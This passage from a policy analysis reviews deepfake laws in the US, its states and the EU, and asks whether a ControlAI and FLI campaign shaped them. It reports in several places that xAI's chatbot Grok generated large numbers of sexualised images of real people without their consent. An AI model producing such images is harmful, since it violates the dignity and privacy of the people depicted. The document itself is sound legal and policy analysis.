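The DEFIANCE Act has come closest. The Senate passed a new version on 13 January 2026, while the Grok scandal was in the news. It would let the subject of a sexual deepfake sue anyone who knowingly made it, shared it, requested and received it, or kept it intending to share it. The subject could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment, and would have ten years to sue after discovering it (Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, 2026). Labelling the image as fake would not protect the defendant.

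FLI wanted this bill to name AI developers and providers as possible defendants, but Semblen's summary mentions no such provision. A victim might argue that a company whose chatbot generated the image had "made" it, but she would then have to show that the company knew she had not consented, or recklessly ignored that possibility, which is harder to prove than negligence.

The House has not voted on the bill. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, its Democratic House sponsor, says it is stuck because her name is on it (DeFrank, 2026, *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress*). Paris Hilton went to the Capitol on 17 November to press for a vote. The bill will expire if the House doesn't hold one before this Congress ends. The digital-rights group Fight for the Future supports the bill because it helps victims without encouraging censorship (Fight for the Future, *Pass the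 DEFIANCE Act!*).

The NO FAKES Act has moved somewhat closer to the campaign's proposals. FLI had asked for a clause on AI tools, and the version that senators reintroduced in April 2025 included one. But the clause covers only products primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas, the kind of limit that FLI had criticised in Salazar's NO AI FRAUD Act. Salazar's bill is therefore a likelier model for the clause than FLI's brief, which came later. The Senate Judiciary Committee scheduled a vote on NO FAKES for 18 June 2026, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026).

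### State laws

States began legislating on deepfakes years before the campaign existed, and almost all now have criminal laws on them, according to *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). Ohio, where Strahler lived, still has no law specifically on deepfakes.

Most of these laws concern intimate images. Virginia passed one in 2019, and Texas, Georgia and Hawaii had followed by early 2024. Washington's governor signed another in March 2024, weeks after the campaign's launch, but a case at a school the previous autumn had prompted it. A state senator whose daughter was one of the girls affected co-wrote the bill. New Jersey followed in April 2025, after lobbying by Francesca Mani.

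Laws on election deepfakes are also common. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that tracks these laws, counted 28 states with them by late 2025. Texas and California passed theirs in 2019, and many others followed in 2024.

These laws have had more trouble in court because they restrict political speech. California passed two in September 2024, after Christopher Kohls made a parody advertisement imitating Kamala Harris's voice. One banned deceptive election deepfakes, and the other required large platforms to remove or label them. Kohls sued, and a federal judge struck down both in August 2025. He found that the ban violated the First Amendment and that the platform law conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

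A few states have passed laws that cover the makers of deepfake tools. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, signed in March 2024, protects people's voices and likenesses and applies to software whose primary purpose is to copy them without permission. The governor had proposed it in January, with strong support from the music industry, before the campaign went public.

California went further in 2025 with a law, backed by San Francisco's city attorney, that can make companies liable for continuing to provide services to a deepfake pornography site after receiving evidence of what the site does. The law could apply to the hosting companies that Miotti and Wasil wanted to cover but, like the UK's rule for hosts, it doesn't require them to monitor their customers.

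Minnesota banned nudification technology in 2026 with a law comparable to the UK's offence. The law began with a group of women who discovered that a man they knew had used a nudification site on their photographs. xAI, the developer of Grok, sued in July to block the law, which suggests that the company thinks it could apply to a general-purpose chatbot. Masnick (2026), in *Nudify stories*, agrees with xAI that the law is too broad to be constitutional, though he has no sympathy for the company.

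None of these state laws appears to have come from the campaign. Their known origins lie with victims, local officials and the music industry.

Victims are also testing whether they need new laws to hold developers responsible. *Csam stories* (Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn, 2026) describes lawsuits in which several victims argue that xAI should be liable for images that Grok generated. If they win, courts will have given victims much of what FLI's clause would have provided, without any action by Congress.

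## European Union: labelling duties and the order of events

The European Union regulates deepfakes mainly through the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that has been taking effect in stages since 2024. Article 50 requires companies to mark and label AI-generated content, including deepfakes. In 2026 the EU added a ban on nudification tools, which is much closer to what the campaign wanted.

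### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 gives separate duties to "providers" and "deployers". A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses the system.

A provider whose system generates images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that AI made or altered it. The mark can be one that people don't see, such as a watermark hidden in the pixels or information stored in the file. This duty covers all synthetic output, even a picture of a dragon, but not tools that only help with standard editing or barely change what the user puts in.

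A deployer who makes a deepfake must clearly disclose that it is artificial, no later than when someone first sees or hears it. The Act's definition of a deepfake is wider than the campaign's, because it includes realistic fakes of objects, places and events and does not depend on consent. The duty applies even if the deployer did not mean to deceive anyone, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out when the European Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026.

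Neither duty applies where the law authorises the use of an AI system to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it, but may do so without spoiling the work, for example with a notice in a film's opening credits.

Suppose a French company runs an image generator, and a Spanish advertising agency uses it to make a realistic picture of a famous footballer drinking a client's orange juice. Article 50 requires the French company to make sure that the file carries a machine-readable mark, and the agency to put a visible label on the advertisement. If the agency leaves off the label, only the agency has broken Article 50. The French company breaks it if the generator adds no mark, even when the agency labels the picture clearly.

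A fan who makes the same picture to amuse friends has no duty to label it, though the generator must still mark the file. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Article 50 requires a label whether or not the footballer agreed to the advertisement, and a label is enough to comply. If he never agreed, the agency may have broken other laws.

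### Dates, penalties and enforcement

Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers with systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their output, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains, but deployers got no extra time to label deepfakes. Lawmakers added the providers' grace period through the "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to the AI Act signed in July (European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026)).

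A company that breaks either duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model, and for AI within very large online platforms and search engines. In the example, Spanish authorities would be responsible for the agency, and the AI Office for the French company if it had also developed the general-purpose model behind its generator. The AI Office would be responsible for Grok on both grounds, because xAI developed both the model and the chatbot, and the chatbot is part of X.

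Companies also have a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. The Commission released the final version on 10 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The code generally asks providers to use several layers of marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), which adds that the Commission has judged the code adequate. Following the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

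On 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties began, the Commission issued its final guidelines on Article 50. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules (Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*).

### The labelling duties came before the campaign

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, required people who used AI to make deepfakes to disclose it. That was more than two and a half years before the campaign began. The provider's duty to mark output came later, but it was part of the political agreement negotiators reached on 9 December 2023.

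ControlAI dates its deepfakes campaign from that same month, and the coalition went public in February 2024. By then, negotiators had already settled the substance of Article 50, so the campaign can have had almost no effect on it, even though the European Parliament did not formally approve the Act until March 2024.

During those final negotiations on the AI Act, ControlAI was lobbying against exemptions for foundation models, the large models on which companies build chatbots and other products. It lists this as a separate campaign from Ban Deepfakes, run in November and December 2023. France, Germany and Italy wanted to let the developers of these models largely regulate themselves. The agreement instead put special rules on models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. ControlAI may have helped bring that about, but those rules are in a different part of the Act and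 have little to do with deepfakes.

FLI had also lobbied on the Act for years, mostly about general-purpose AI, so it may have had some influence before the campaign existed. The dates rule out influence by the campaign itself.

### Whether labels are enough

Labelling was not the campaign's goal. In its brief on the US bills, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), like Miotti and Wasil, argued that sexual deepfakes do harm even when everyone knows they are fake. FLI thought labels useful but "likely insufficient" unless the law also imposed liability for the harm.

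FLI also objected that people can easily remove a disclaimer. It warned that removing it could make a deepfake more deceptive than before. Once viewers expect fakes to carry a label, they may be quicker to trust a fake without one.

The case for labels is much stronger for fraud and political deception, which work only if people believe the fake. A video of a finance minister recommending an investment is useless to a fraudster if viewers can see that AI made it. The Commission justifies the rules this way, and expects them to reduce "the risk of deception and manipulation".

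A fraudster will not voluntarily label a video, but a social network could still scan uploads for the provider's mark and warn its users. However, someone could damage the mark by re-recording the video, or avoid it by using software that adds none.

Labels also interfere less with free speech than a ban does. Under a labelling rule, a satirist can publish a fake speech by a president if he discloses that it is fake. California's ban on election deepfakes, by contrast, failed in court. Article 50 applies to deepfakes of every kind, while the main British and American laws cover only intimate images.

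Labels are therefore a reasonable answer to deception and a poor one to sexual abuse.

### The directive on violence against women

The EU dealt with sexual deepfakes more directly in a 2024 directive on violence against women. A directive sets out what national laws must achieve, and member states have until June 2027 to comply with this one. They must criminalise producing or altering material so that a person appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, and then making it accessible to the public, if the person did not consent and the conduct is likely to cause serious harm.

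The directive's offence is narrower than the UK's creation offence because it does not cover someone who makes a sexual deepfake and keeps it private. Member states can adopt broader offences.

The campaign did not cause this either. The Commission's proposal for the directive, made in March 2022, already covered manipulated images, and negotiators agreed on the text on 6 February 2024, around the time the coalition went public.

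On 22 February 2024, FLI published *Disrupting the Deepfake Pipeline in Europe*, which proposed using corporate criminal liability under the directive to protect people from pornographic deepfakes. This would have applied a law aimed mainly at individuals to companies as well, much as FLI's amendments tried to do in the United States. The directive also requires member states to punish aiding and abetting, which might cover a company that knowingly helped people make and publish such images. That requirement would be much harder to use against a developer that had only been careless. Member states also differ on when a company can commit a crime, so the result could vary by country.

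### The ban on nudification tools

The Digital Omnibus also added nudification tools to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. It has also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

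A provider breaks the ban by putting a system on the EU market in either of these situations:

1. The system's intended purpose is to make such material.
2. The system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification, and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse.

An app advertised as able to undress women is an example of the first. A general-purpose chatbot could be an example of the second if users can upload a photograph, ask for a nude version and usually get one. The regulation's introductory text suggests safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abuse. The original developer would probably not be liable if someone else had to retrain the model extensively to make it produce these images.

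A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to make such material. Like the labelling duty, the ban does not apply to private individuals acting for purely personal purposes, so the criminal law would normally deal with a man who uses an app at home to make a fake nude image of a colleague.

The ban also excludes partly nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts, so it would normally not cover Grok's bikini pictures. The UK's creation offence may not cover them either.

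The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The Commission is already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how nudification apps reach users through their platforms (Stanciuc, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). It is also consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026).

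This law comes closer to the campaign's demand on developers than any other passed since 2024 in the UK, the EU or the US Congress. It requires reasonable precautions, and its introductory text addresses the other two parts of the demand, which concern easily bypassed safeguards and illegal training data. It also applies to general-purpose systems, which the UK's ban on nudification tools mostly does not cover.

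It still falls well short of the campaign's full proposal. It does not cover fraudulent or political deepfakes, puts no duty on companies that only rent out computing power, and gives victims no new right to sue.

### Where the ban came from

The Grok scandal explains both the ban's timing and its unusual reach, so the similarity of the texts is not good evidence of the campaign's influence.

The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act, the Omnibus, did not include a ban on nudification tools. By early January 2026, Grok was generating about 6,700 sexualised images an hour (Euronews, 2026). On 15 January, 57 members of the European Parliament, from the centre-right to the far left, called on the Commission to ban nudification apps under the AI Act. MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) describes their appeal as a response to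 Grok.

Parliament adopted its amendments to the Omnibus on 26 March, and negotiators agreed on the ban in early May (Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026)). In Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*, Michael McNamara, the Irish member who led Parliament's work on the Omnibus, takes credit for bringing the issue into it and does not mention the campaign.

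A ban limited to purpose-built apps would not have covered Grok, the general-purpose chatbot that caused the outcry. Lawmakers had to find a rule for developers whose systems people misuse, and a duty to take reasonable precautions was an obvious choice. The AI Act already defined "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which gave them some of the wording.

Other groups were working on the same problem. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a digital-rights organisation, argued in April that the ban should not make developers liable for other people's misuse if they had taken appropriate precautions and their systems did not explicitly facilitate sexual deepfakes. It was particularly worried about open-source developers. The final text partly meets these concerns because it requires only reasonable safeguards and takes account of how a developer releases its system.

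The Commission, Interpol and about a hundred others also called for a ban on nudification tools, according to a Euronews headline (2026). Some of the campaign's former partners may have been among them. But ControlAI had ended its deepfakes campaign about eighteen months before the Grok scandal, and no lawmaker appears to have credited the campaign with the ban. The campaign had proposed a similar rule two years earlier, so indirect influence is possible, but the scandal is a much better explanation for the ban.
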